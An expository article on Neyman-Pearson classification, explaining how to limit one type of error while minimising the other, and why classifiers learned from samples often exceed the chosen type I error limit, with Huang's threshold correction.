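# Neyman-Pearson classification: why an exact limit on one kind of error is hard to meet when learning from samples

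## Two kinds of error and the best rule when the distributions are known

Neyman-Pearson classification is a method for sorting cases into two classes when the user needs to limit how often one kind of error occurs. A spam filter, for example, can send a regular message to the junk folder or let spam into the inbox, and most people mind the lost message far more. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) use this example in *Imbalanced classification* to illustrate errors that differ in seriousness. The Neyman-Pearson approach sets a ceiling on the more serious error, say one regular message misplaced in a hundred, and looks for the filter that catches the most spam among those that stay within it.

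Call regular mail class 0 and spam class 1. A classifier h looks at the measurements x of a case (for a message, perhaps its word counts and its sender) and either flags the case, which means assigning it to class 1, or leaves it alone. Its type I error, R0(h), is the probability that it flags a case from class 0. Its type II error, R1(h), is the probability that it fails to flag a case from class 1. Statisticians call 1 − R1 the power, and doctors call it sensitivity. Both errors are rates within a class: R0 = 0.01 means one regular message in every hundred regular messages, however much spam arrives alongside them. If α is the largest type I error the user allows, the problem is:

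minimise R1(h) over all classifiers h with R0(h) ≤ α.

At least one classifier always meets the limit, because the rule that never flags anything has R0 = 0. That rule is useless, though, because it also has R1 = 1, meaning it misses every case it should flag.

Authors disagree about which class to protect, even within medicine. Scott and Nowak (2004), in *A Neyman-Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, limit the share of healthy patients whom a cancer test sends for needless treatment or further screening, and then minimise the number of missed cancers. Feng and colleagues make the diseased patients class 0, so their type I error is calling a sick person healthy. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) also limits the rate of misses (the false negative rate). Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, reports that some disease-screening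 studies fix the sensitivity and maximise the specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test clears), while others do the reverse. Swapping the labels turns one version into the other, so the mathematics is the same. From here on, class 0 is the protected class, whose error is limited, and class 1 is the class to detect.

### The likelihood ratio

The solution for known distributions comes from hypothesis testing. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared the two errors to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. They wrote that which error is worse depends on the punishment and on the danger that released criminals pose. They left that balance to the investigator and used mathematics to show how to hold one risk at a chosen level while making the other as small as possible.

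Suppose the user knows the probability density of the measurements in each class, f0(x) and f1(x). The likelihood ratio L(x) = f1(x)/f0(x) measures how much more typical x is of class 1 than of class 0. A classifier can flag a case when L(x) exceeds a threshold η. If η gives this rule a type I error of exactly α, then by the Neyman-Pearson lemma no classifier with type I error at most α has a lower type II error.

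Flagging the cases near x adds type I error in proportion to f0(x) and detection in proportion to f1(x), so L(x) is the detection gained per unit of type I error. The best rule therefore flags the cases with the highest ratio first and works down until the type I error reaches α.

The proof makes this exact by comparing the places where two rules differ. Let A be the set of measurements that the likelihood ratio rule flags, and B the set that some rival flags, where the rival also has type I error at most α. Write P0 and P1 for probabilities under the two classes. On the part of A outside B, f1 is larger than η times f0. On the part of B outside A, it is at most η times f0. And class 0 puts at least as much probability on the first part as on the second, because P0(A) = α and P0(B) ≤ α. Together these give

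P1(A outside B) ≥ η·P0(A outside B) ≥ η·P0(B outside A) ≥ P1(B outside A).

Adding P1(A ∩ B), the probability of the region that both rules flag, to both sides gives P1(A) ≥ P1(B), so the rival detects no more than the likelihood ratio rule.

Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that any increasing function of L produces the same classifier as L if the threshold is adjusted to match. A user who has a score that ranks cases in the same order as L, and who can find the right threshold for it, therefore doesn't need to know the two densities.

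Two normal distributions make a convenient example. Let a blood marker have mean 0 in class 0 and mean 2 in class 1, with variance 1 in both. Then L(x) = exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so thresholding L amounts to flagging every marker value above some cut-off c. For α = 0.05 the cut-off must leave 5% of class 0 above it, which gives c = 1.645 and η = 3.63. A class 1 case exceeds 1.645 with probability 0.639. The best test thus detects about 64% of class 1 and misses 36%. Other limits give other points on the trade-off curve, the lowest attainable type II error as a function of α:

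| Limit α | Cut-off c | Threshold η | Type II error R1 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.326 | 14.2 | 0.628 | 0.372 |
| 0.05 | 1.645 | 3.63 | 0.361 | 0.639 |
| 0.10 | 1.282 | 1.76 | 0.236 | 0.764 |
| 0.159 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.159 | 0.841 |

Another rule, which flags marker values above 1.96 or below −1.96, also has type I error 0.05, but its power is only 0.516. Half of its type I error comes from values below −1.96, which are hundreds of times more likely in class 0 than in class 1.

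### Ties

With a continuous marker, the user can always place the cut-off so that the type I error is exactly α, but this may be impossible with a coarse measurement. For example, a test might return low, medium or high with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 in class 0, and 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 in class 1. The likelihood ratios are 1/3, 3.75 and 20. If the limit is 0.05, flagging only the high results gives a power of 0.40 and a type I error of 0.02, which leaves 0.03 of the allowed error unused. Flagging the medium results too raises the type I error to 0.10, which exceeds the limit.

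Randomisation puts it to use. The version of the lemma that Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, give for this situation flags every case with L above the threshold k, no case with L below it, and a case exactly at k with probability

(α − P0(L > k)) / P0(L = k).

In the example, the probability of flagging a medium result is (0.05 − 0.02)/0.08 = 0.375. This raises the test's type I error to exactly 0.05 and its power to 0.5125. Two patients with the same result may then get different answers, which a clinic could find hard to defend.

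Because of ties, the trade-off curve for this test is a staircase without randomisation, and raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.09 does not reduce the other kind of error. Hardt and Recht show that tossing a biased coin to choose between two classifiers can achieve any weighted average of their error pairs. This replaces the steps with straight lines. Scott and Nowak leave randomised tests out of their analysis and assume that some classifier has an error rate exactly equal to the limit.

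### A limit or a price

The main alternative to a limit is cost-sensitive classification. Here the user names a cost C0 for flagging a class 0 case and a cost C1 for missing a class 1 case, and looks for the rule with the lowest expected cost,

C0·π0·R0 + C1·π1·R1,

where π0 and π1 are the shares of the two classes in the population. The best rule again thresholds the likelihood ratio, this time at η = C0π0/(C1π1). Hardt and Recht build their proof of the lemma on this fact. They choose costs for which the threshold rule with type I error α is the cheapest of all rules; a rival that kept the limit and missed fewer cases would be cheaper still, which is a contradiction. For known distributions, then, a limit and a cost ratio are two ways of picking from one family of rules (and cost weights can help in computing a solution to the limited problem).

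Setting the threshold from a cost ratio requires knowing the class frequencies. Setting it from a limit on one kind of error does not, because R0 and R1 are rates within a class and don't change with the mix of classes. In the blood marker example, the 5% limit gives a cut-off of 1.645 in any population, but the cost ratio that leads to the same cut-off depends heavily on the population. If the classes are equally common, a false flag must cost 3.6 times as much as a miss, whereas if class 1 makes up 1% of cases, a miss must cost 27 times as much as a false flag. Someone who applied the 3.6 to 1 ratio where class 1 is 1% of cases would get a cut-off of 3.94 and detect fewer than 3% of class 1 cases.

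Class frequencies are often the least reliable part of the data. Scott and Nowak give the example of a cancer research institution, where the share of patients with the disease is unlikely to match the share in the general population. Engineers who study machine faults often have to break machines on purpose, at high cost, so the number of faulty examples in their data depends on the budget rather than on how often machines fail.

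Costs are also hard to assign. Huang observes that harms such as anxiety and pain are difficult to cost precisely, and Feng and colleagues add that assigning the values can be immoral as well as difficult. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues from a practitioner's perspective that an error rate is easier to interpret and choose than a cost, especially with more than two classes.

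Setting a limit also takes judgement. As the figures above show, choosing 5% commits the user to some exchange rate between the errors, even if nobody works it out. The limit also doesn't determine what share of flags will be false. If class 1 makes up 1% of cases, only about 11% of the flags from the best 5% test for the blood marker are correct, and computing that figure still requires the class frequencies. Scott and Nowak advise using whichever number the user can set more realistically. For a network intrusion detector, that may well be the limit, since the operator knows how many alarms the staff can inspect.

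### Learning from samples

Someone who builds a real filter does not know f0 or f1. As Rigollet and Tong describe, the builder has only a sample of n0 cases from class 0 and a sample of n1 cases from class 1. The builder therefore cannot compute the likelihood ratio or the true type I error of any candidate classifier, only sample errors, which are the shares of mistakes on the data. Because any sample could be unrepresentative, a learned classifier can keep the limit only with some probability or on average, and researchers differ over which to aim for.

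Learning theory starts by fixing a class of classifiers, such as all rules that flag the cases on one side of a straight line. The target is the classifier in this class with the lowest type II error among those whose type I error R0 is at most α. It may have a higher type II error than the lemma's rule, which need not belong to the class. A learned classifier's excess type II error is its type II error minus the target's. The standard learning method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the classifier with the lowest sample error. Its Neyman-Pearson form picks the one with the lowest sample type II error among those whose sample type I error stays under a set level.

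If the set of allowed classifiers is unrestricted, the error on the sample can be very different from the true error. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of a classifier that memorises its data. Points are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the true label is 0 below one half and 1 above it. The classifier repeats the label of every point in the sample and assigns 1 to all other points. It makes no mistakes on the sample but is wrong on half of all new points. All of these mistakes are on points from the protected class, labelled 0, so the type I error is 0 on the sample while the true type I error is 1.

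A classifier's sample error can be misleading when the same data were used to choose the classifier. For a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, implies that the sample type I error on n0 cases differs from the true one by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2·n0·ε²). With 1,000 cases and ε = 0.05, that is 1.3%. But empirical risk minimization (ERM) searches through many candidates, and the one it picks may be the one whose sample error is furthest below its true error by chance. Uniform convergence addresses this by guaranteeing that, with high probability, the sample errors of all classifiers in the class are close to their true errors at once, including that of the classifier ERM picks.

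For a finite class, uniform convergence follows from adding up the failure probabilities. A thousand candidates multiply the bound by a thousand, which makes it useless at 1,000 cases, but about 2,400 cases bring it back to 1.3%. This counting does not work for straight lines, because there are infinitely many of them. The bound can instead use the number of different ways the class can label a finite set of points, which the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "flag everything above c" have VC dimension 1 because they can either flag or not flag any single point, but cannot flag the lower of two points without also flagging the higher. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor substitute for VC dimension.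 Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, gives the example of sine curves, which have a single parameter, their frequency, but infinite VC dimension.

In Sterkenburg's account, the central theorem of the field is that a class of classifiers has uniform convergence, and can be learned by ERM, exactly when its VC dimension V is finite. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to (V + log(1/δ))/ε², where ε is the margin of error and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. In the Neyman-Pearson problem, this requirement applies separately to each class of data, so more spam does not improve the estimate of the error on regular mail. A small limit also requires many cases, because the margin must be small relative to the limit. If the limit is 0.05, a margin of 0.05 allows the true type I error to be twice the limit, and cutting the margin to 0.01 takes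 about 25 times as many class 0 cases.

These sample sizes are sufficient for every possible distribution, so they are often larger than necessary for a particular one. Sterkenburg also warns that the guarantee describes how often the procedure succeeds over repeated draws of the data, and strictly does not apply to the particular classifier learned from one draw.

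## What it can mean for a learned classifier to keep the limit

A learning algorithm turns a training sample into a classifier, ĥ, and a different sample from the same population would usually have produced a different classifier. The true type I error R0(ĥ) therefore varies with the luck of the draw. "Keeping the limit α" can then mean at least five things:

- (a) Certain control: R0(ĥ) ≤ α for every possible training sample.
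- (b) Control in probability: R0(ĥ) ≤ α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample.
- (c) Control in expectation: the average of R0(ĥ) over all training samples is at most α.
- (d) Relaxed control: R0(ĥ) ≤ α + ε0 with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε0 is a slack that the user accepts.
- (e) Sample control: the share of class 0 cases that ĥ flags in the data at hand is at most α.

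The names for (b) and (c) are Huang's. A learner that meets (a) also meets (b), (c) and (d), and one that meets (b) also meets (d). Version (e) implies none of the others, because it puts no condition on the true error. The classifier that memorises its sample meets (e) with a true type I error of 1.

### Why no learner can be certain

Suppose that one regular message in ten is an invoice, that invoices look much like spam, and that the limit is 5%. A sample of 100 regular messages contains no invoices with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A filter trained on such a sample may well flag invoices, and if it flags them all, its type I error is at least 10%. Under (a), such a sample counts as a failure, however rare it is.

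This problem affects every learner that ever flags anything. Take a learner that, after some sample, flags a point x. If nothing is known about class 0, half of class 0 might sit at x, with the other half spread evenly over the class 0 points in the sample. In that population the sample could still occur, with a tiny but positive probability, and the classifier learned from it would have a type I error of at least one half. A learner that meets (a) in every population must therefore never flag anything. (For continuous measurements, small regions around the points take the place of the points.)

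But someone who knew f0 could calculate the 1.645 cut-off for the blood marker without any class 0 data, and would meet (a) exactly.

### Four learners compared

The table applies the remaining versions to four invented learners, with α = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and ε0 = 0.02.

| True type I error across samples | Average | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 in half of samples, 0.09 in the other half | 0.050 | fails | meets | fails |
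| 0.04 in 95% of samples, 0.60 in the other 5% | 0.068 | meets | fails | meets |
| 0.06 in every sample | 0.060 | fails | fails | meets |
| 0 in every sample (never flags) | 0 | meets | meets | meets |

The learner in the first row meets (c) because its good and bad samples cancel out. It fails (b) for every δ below one half, and would meet (d) only with a slack of at least 0.04. We can't tell from these figures whether it meets (e), which depends on its sample errors.

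In the second row, the learner keeps the limit as often as (b) requires, but it flags 60% of class 0 when it fails. Version (b) limits how often the learner fails but not how badly, so the average type I error could be as high as (1 − δ)α + δ, which is 0.0975 here.

Either version can guarantee the other if its numbers are tightened. If the average type I error is at most α·δ, Markov's inequality (a bound on how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average) implies that R0 exceeds α with probability at most δ. With α and δ both at 0.05, the average would have to be at most 0.0025, or one regular message in 400, which is usually far stricter than necessary. Going from (b) to (c) takes less tightening. If R0 is below 0.04 in 99% of samples, its average is below 0.05.

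Version (e) is the easiest to check and is common in practice. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested it on 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, drawn from the same two normal distributions as the blood marker. In each data set, they chose the lowest cut-off with a sample type I error of at most 0.05. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true type I error within the limit. Tong, Feng and Li call the probability of exceeding the limit the violation rate, and version (b) requires this rate to be at most δ.

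Meeting version (e) does not guarantee meeting version (c) either. In one of Huang's simulations, with six markers and 100 cases per class, classifiers tuned to a sample type I error of 5% had an average true type I error of 10.6%.

### The second requirement: excess type II error

The never-flag rule in the last row meets every version, including (a) and (e), but detects nothing. So a useful guarantee must also bound the excess type II error, which authors measure against two different benchmarks.

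Scott and Nowak compare the learned classifier with both the best rule in the learner's own class and the lemma's rule, which is the best of all rules. Suppose a learner for the blood marker can use only rules that flag values far from zero in either direction. At a limit of 0.05, the best of these misses 48.4% of class 1, while the lemma's rule misses 36.1%. If the learned classifier misses 50%, its excess is 1.6 percentage points against the best rule in its class and 13.9 against the best of all rules. More data can remove the 1.6 points, but removing the other 12.3 requires a richer class of rules.

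The two benchmarks sometimes coincide. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) describes a case in which the markers follow multivariate normal distributions with equal covariance matrices in the two classes. No nonlinear combination of the markers then does better than the best linear one.

In *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2015) combine (b) with the more demanding benchmark. They want both R0(ĥ) ≤ α and an excess over the best of all rules that shrinks at a known rate as the sample grows, each with high probability. They call these two conditions the NP oracle inequalities. An oracle is the rule that someone who knew the distributions would choose.

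Their example shows how much a strict limit can raise type II error. The data come from 246 children and other patients in a German trial on neuroblastoma, a cancer, and the protected class is the 56 high-risk patients. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, their method classified an average of 3.8% of high-risk patients as low-risk, against a limit of 5%. Penalised logistic regression, a standard method that does not enforce the limit, misclassified 52.9% of them. But their method also classified 76.1% of low-risk patients as high-risk, compared with 10.3% for logistic regression. The 3.8% average is evidence about (c), but it does not show how often individual classifiers exceeded 5%, which is what matters for (b).

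The benchmark also separates (b) from (d). A learner with a relaxed guarantee can meet (b) if the user sets its limit to α − ε0. Its type II error is then close to the best attainable at α − ε0, which may be much higher than the best attainable at α. For the blood marker with α = 0.05 and ε0 = 0.04, the best rule at the reduced limit of 0.01 misses 62.8% of class 1, compared with 36.1% at 0.05. Under (d), the excess type II error can be negative, because a classifier that uses the slack may miss fewer class 1 cases than any rule that keeps the limit α.

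### One score for both errors

With two separate requirements, it can be unclear which of two classifiers is better. For example, with a limit of 0.05, one cut-off for the blood marker gives a type I error of 0.06 and a type II error of 0.328, while another gives 0.01 and 0.628. Scott (2005), in *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification*, argues against the simplest policy, which is to reject the first cut-off because it breaks the limit, and proposes a single score instead.

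Scott argues that if breaking the limit counts as an infinite loss, a learner has an infinite expected loss as soon as some samples, however improbable, lead it over the limit, so almost every useful learner looks equally bad. In practice the user also has only an estimate of R0, and for a classifier close to the limit, that estimate can fall on either side by chance. Replacing the infinite loss with a fixed finite one does not solve this problem, because for a classifier with R0 exactly at α, the bias of the estimated loss does not vanish even with unlimited test data. Scott adds that many practitioners would accept a type I error slightly over the limit in return for a large drop in missed cases.

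His score, where lower is better, is

(1/α)·max(R0 − α, 0) + R1.

A classifier's score is its type II error plus, if its type I error exceeds the limit α, a penalty of 1/α times the excess. With this weight, the best rule at limit α has the lowest score. Going slightly over the limit reduces the type II error by about η per unit of extra type I error, where η is the likelihood ratio threshold at α, so any weight of at least η removes the gain. The user doesn't know η, but the best rule flags only cases with a likelihood ratio above η, so it detects at least a fraction ηα of class 1. This fraction can't exceed 1, so η can't exceed 1/α.

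For the blood marker, η is 3.63 and 1/α is 20. The best rule scores 0.361, and the cut-off with R0 = 0.06 scores 0.2 + 0.328 = 0.528. With a weight of 1 instead of 20, that cut-off would score 0.338, which is lower, and therefore better, than the best rule's score.

Scott also considers a version that counts only the part of R1 above the best attainable level. The best rule minimises this version for any weight, but computing it requires knowing the best attainable R1, so he recommends it for theory and simulations.

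Tong, Feng and Zhao (2016), in *A survey on Neyman-Pearson classification and suggestions for future research*, object that measures of the first type encourage a type II error below the best rule's, possibly at the expense of the type I error. The weight 1/α resolves this for the overall minimum, but an imperfect classifier that breaks the limit can still score better than one that keeps it. Here the cut-off that breaks the limit has the better (lower) score, 0.528 against 0.628, but someone bound by a regulation would have to choose the other. Scott's ranking is more sensible for a user whose limit is a round number chosen by judgement. It also distinguishes an error of 0.051 from one of 0.6, while (b) treats them as equal failures.

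Estimating the score from test data also introduces an upward bias. With a limit of 0.1, 100 test cases from class 0 and a true R0 exactly at the limit, the estimated excess averages about 0.012 instead of 0. The score multiplies the excess by 10, so the estimated score is about 0.12 too high on average. The bias shrinks with more test data, and Scott thinks it may even help, since it favours classifiers with a lower type I error.

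### Control in probability or in expectation

Rigollet and Tong argue for (b) over (d). In their view, the original Neyman-Pearson principle is to hold the type I error below a level fixed in advance, and earlier work on learning compromised by allowing slack. They have anomaly detection and medical diagnosis in mind. Tong and colleagues, who ran the simulation with 1,000 data sets, list other areas where users often fix a limit in advance, including network security and the prediction of armed conflict. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) extends (b) to limits on both kinds of error at once, for classifiers that may leave some cases undecided, and applies it to predicting recidivism and credit default.

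Version (c) is more common in work on medical tests, though Huang describes its use there as implicit. Huang includes research on combining biomarkers in this group, such as *Linear biomarker combination for constrained classification* (Huang and Sanda, 2022), which illustrates its method by detecting aggressive prostate cancer.

The better choice depends on how many classifiers the user will train. The average in (c) is also the probability that a classifier not yet trained will flag a class 0 case not yet seen. A mail provider that trains a separate filter for each of a million similar mailboxes can therefore expect to misplace at most about 5% of regular messages overall, although some customers may lose many more. A hospital that trains one test and uses it for ten years can't average over many classifiers. With the learner in the first row of the table, it has an even chance of getting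 a test whose error is nearly twice the limit, so (b) is the more relevant guarantee for the hospital.

At the usual small values of δ, (b) is also the stricter of the two for the same α. Huang finds that, for the classifiers studied, the two kinds of control are nearly the same when the user tolerates failure in half of all samples. Being surer than that requires a safety margin, which is wide when class 0 data are scarce. Huang applied both kinds of control to blood measurements from 64 women with breast cancer and 52 healthy women, with cancer as the protected class. A test designed to miss 5% of cancers on average cleared an estimated 37.6% of healthy women. A test designed to miss at most 10%, with probability 0.9, cleared no more despite its looser limit, at an estimated 35.1%. In simulations with three markers, the corresponding figures were 45.3% and 48.5% with 100 cases per class,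 and 45.9% and 56.0% with 500.

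## Why a limit on the sample error lets the true error run over

The straightforward way to learn under a limit is empirical risk minimization (ERM) with the sample type I error held to at most α. The classifier it picks often has a true type I error above α. One cause is sampling noise, which affects even a rule chosen before the data are seen. The other is selection, because a search through many rules tends to pick one whose sample error is low by luck.

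### Noise in a single count

Suppose the limit on type I error is 0.05 and a rule's true error is 0.06. On 200 class 0 cases, the rule passes the check if it flags 10 or fewer. The number it flags follows a binomial distribution with mean 12 and standard deviation 3.4, so it passes with probability 0.34 even though it breaks the limit. A rule with a true error of 0.04 meets the limit but fails the check 18% of the time.

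Collecting more data narrows the range of true errors for which this happens but doesn't eliminate it. With 2,000 class 0 cases, the rule with a true error of 0.06 passes about 3% of the time, but one with a true error of 0.052 still passes more than a third of the time.

Noise explains why only about half of the 1,000 cut-offs in the blood marker simulation kept the limit. Each cut-off was set where the sample error reached 5%, and the true error there was about equally likely to be above or below 5%. Tong and colleagues also tried five-fold cross-validation, splitting the class 0 data into five parts and averaging the errors measured on each, but again only about half of the classifiers kept the limit. Cross-validation couldn't have helped, because a rule of the form "flag everything above c" needs no training, so its average error over five equal parts is the same as its sample error.

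Noise alone raises the average true error only slightly, though. Suppose there are 100 class 0 cases and the learner sets the lowest cut-off that flags at most five of them, which is the sixth-highest value. A new class 0 case is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it lands above the cut-off with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. With 500 cases, the probability is 5.2%.

### Searching among many rules

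Now suppose that there are 20 candidate rules, each using a different blood marker, and that the markers are unrelated to one another in class 0. Every rule has a true type I error of 0.08. On 200 class 0 cases, any one of them passes the 5% check with probability 0.069, but the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.069)^20 = 0.76.

The table gives this chance for other errors and other numbers of candidates.

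| True type I error of every candidate | 1 candidate | 5 candidates | 20 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 34% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.08 | 7% | 30% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 56% |

A rule that breaks the limit but passes the sample check does harm only if ERM picks it. This is likely, because rules that flag more of class 0 usually flag more of class 1 too. For the blood marker in the earlier examples, a cut-off with a true type I error of 0.08 detects 72% of class 1, while the best cut-off within the limit detects 64%. If both pass the check, the one that breaks the limit will usually detect more of class 1 in the sample, so ERM will choose it over the other.

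The candidates in a real search are rarely independent. Two nearly identical lines flag nearly the same cases, so their sample errors differ from their true errors by similar amounts. An infinite class of lines therefore behaves more like a modest number of independent candidates. Uniform convergence limits how far any candidate's sample error can be from its true error, but it doesn't give how far the true error typically exceeds the limit.

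Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, measured overruns for models that had to meet limits on several rates at once. They trained a small neural network to predict reoffending, with limits on how far the rate of positive predictions among reoffenders in any one group could exceed the overall rate. Averaged over 100 runs, the network met every limit on its training data with half a percentage point to spare, but exceeded the worst-affected limit by 3.8 points on test data. For a model that matched business listings, the worst violation was 2.6 points on training data and 7.3 on test data. Enforcing the limits on separate data helped most for the largest networks, as one would expect if richer classes of models have more chances to meet the limits on the training sample by luck.

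The overrun is larger when a limit applies to a small group. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) reports the largest gaps between training and test results on a problem with 16 regional limits, some of them based on very little data. Violations were at most 0.095 in training but ranged from 0.075 to 0.19 in testing. The gaps were much smaller on the larger data sets.

### The size of the selection effect for linear classifiers

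Huang calculates the size of the effect for linear classifiers, which multiply each measurement by a weight, add up the results and flag the case if the total exceeds a threshold. For any given weights, the plain method sets the threshold as low as the sample limit allows, so it only has to search over the weights.

The analysis compares three classifiers. The learned one is ĥ, and the best linear classifier at limit α is h*. The third, h̃, has the learned weights but a different threshold, the one at which its true type I error is exactly α. Write R̂0 for the sample type I error. In terms of errors, and without the smaller terms, Huang's decomposition is

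R0(ĥ) − α ≈ [α − R̂0(h*)] + [R̂0(h*) − R̂0(h̃)].

The right-hand side equals α − R̂0(h̃). If α is 5% and h̃ happens to flag only 3% of class 0 in the sample, the learner lowers the threshold to use up the remaining 2 percentage points, and the true error rises to about 7%.

The term α − R̂0(h*) is the sampling noise of a single fixed rule. It averages zero, and its typical size shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the total number of cases. The term R̂0(h*) − R̂0(h̃) comes from choosing the weights with the same data. Both classifiers have a true type I error of α, so any difference between their sample errors is due to chance.

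This luck shrinks as n^(−2/3), for the following reason. Suppose the learned weights lie at a distance s from the best ones. Close to the optimum, the true loss of detection grows only as s², just as the ground falls away slowly near the top of a hill. The gain from luck comes from the cases that the two classifiers treat differently. Their share of the population is proportional to s, so the luck is of size √(s/n). For small s the luck outweighs the loss, and the search drifts away from the best weights until the two balance. Setting √(s/n) = s² gives s = n^(−1/3), and at that distance the luck is worth n^(−2/3). (The rate for the weights, which statisticians call cube-root asymptotics, is a result of Huang and Sanda.)

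The selection term has a definite sign on average, unlike sampling noise. If the sample understates the type I error for some choice of weights, the learner can lower the threshold, and each unit of type I error this allows adds about λ units of detection, where λ is the ratio of the two classes' densities at the threshold. In effect, the learner maximises its luck on class 1 plus λ times its luck on class 0, minus the true loss of detection. All three are zero at the best weights, so the total luck at the weights the learner chooses cannot be negative. Huang proves that the luck on each class is positive on average. The true type I error therefore tends to exceed the limit, and the sample type II error tends to be too low.

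Huang's simulations imitate cancer detection. Cancer patients are class 0, so the type I error is the share of cancers missed. The limit is 5%, so sensitivity must be at least 95%. The simplest of the four scenarios has three independent markers with variance 1, whose mean is 0 in healthy people and 0.9 in patients. A second version adds three uninformative markers, which have the same distribution in both groups. The table shows the average true type I error over 1,000 data sets for the plain method and for Huang's corrected one. The column for a fixed marker comes from the ranking argument above and contains no selection effect.

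| Cases per class | One fixed marker | Plain, 3 markers | Plain, 6 markers | Corrected, 3 markers | Corrected, 6 markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9% | 8.1% | 10.6% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 200 | 5.5% | 7.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 5.3% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 400 | 5.2% | 6.1% | 7.1% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

With six markers, the plain method's overrun falls from 5.6 points at 100 cases per class to 1.8 points at 500, which is 0.32 times its starting value. Shrinkage in proportion to n^(−2/3) would give a ratio of 0.34, and n^(−1/2) would give 0.45. Results are similar in the other three scenarios, which include unequal variances, correlated markers and a mixture of two cancer subtypes. At 100 cases per class, their average error is between 7.8% and 8.6% with three markers and between 10.0% and 11.0% with six.

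In theory, the effect of selection becomes small compared with noise once samples are large enough, because it shrinks like n^(−2/3) and noise shrinks like n^(−1/2). These samples are too small for that. With 100 patients, noise gives the true error of a single fixed marker a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, which is less than the plain method's average overrun with either set of markers.

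The overrun also makes useless markers look useful. At 100 cases per class, the plain three-marker test clears 52.7% of healthy people and the six-marker test clears 55.9%, while the best linear rule within the limit clears only 46.6%. Someone who tried both tests on new healthy volunteers would conclude that the extra markers helped, when they had only pushed the true error further over the limit. After Huang's correction, the three-marker test does better, clearing 45.3% compared with 43.5% for the six-marker test.

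### Correcting the threshold

Cross-validation can give a worse estimate of the overrun than the sample error does, even though it tests each classifier on data not used to train it. Huang (2026) found this in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, which studies linear classifiers that minimise a weighted sum of the two errors instead of obeying a limit. With three markers and 300 cases per class, ten-fold cross-validation missed the classifier's true class 0 error by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the sample error.

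Cross-validation had almost no bias in these simulations, but it measures the errors of ten other classifiers, each trained on nine-tenths of the data. Their weights and thresholds differ from the final ones by an amount of order n^(−1/3), and the error on a single class changes by a similar amount. In large samples, this change exceeds the n^(−1/2) noise in the sample error. The weighted sum of errors changes much less, because near its minimum a rise in one error offsets a fall in the other.

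Huang's alternative, cross-audit projection, uses the splits only to estimate a bias. For the classifier with a limit, it works as follows:

1. Split the data at random into halves, class by class, and learn a classifier on each half.
2. Compare the threshold from the half that supplied the weights with the threshold that the same weights would need on the other half.
3. Repeat with new splits (Huang uses 16) and average the difference. This estimates the bias of a threshold learned from half the data.
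4. Multiply the difference by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, because a bias of order n^(−2/3) shrinks by that factor when the sample doubles. Subtract the result from the threshold learned on all the data.

The weights do not change. In the table, the corrected errors are close to those for a fixed marker, so the correction removes nearly all of the selection effect. The small excess that remains is also present with a fixed marker.

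For control in probability, Huang first uses the binomial distribution to make the sample limit stricter, then applies the same correction. The target in the simulations is to miss at most 10% of cancers with probability 0.9. With 100 cases per class in the simplest scenario, the stricter limit alone met this target in 82.3% of data sets with three markers and 69.0% with six. The correction raised these figures to 89.9% and 88.8%. Across all scenarios and sample sizes, the corrected method kept the limit in 83% to 93% of data sets. The lowest figures all occur at 200 cases per class, where even a fixed marker would keep the limit only 86% of the time because of rounding to whole cases. Huang proves that the probability converges to 0.9 with or without the correction, so the evidence that the correction helps in small samples comes from the simulations.

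The comparison method in these simulations comes from *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021). It derives its threshold from the model behind linear discriminant analysis, which assumes normal distributions with the same covariance matrix in both classes. Where that model holds, the classifier kept the limit in 77% to 82% of Huang's data sets, still short of 90%. With correlated markers of unequal variance in the patients, the share for three markers fell from 52% at 100 cases per class to 17% at 500. More data made the result worse, probably because the estimates varied less around a threshold that the wrong model had misplaced.

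### The breast cancer data

Huang took the breast cancer data from a study in Coimbra, Portugal, which Patrício, Pereira and colleagues (2018) describe in *Using Resistin, glucose, age and BMI*. The classifiers combine age, body mass index and blood levels of glucose and resistin, a protein. When Huang minimised a weighted sum of errors on these data, the classifier missed 2 of the 64 cancers in the sample, or 3.1%, but the corrected estimate of its true miss rate was 8.5%.

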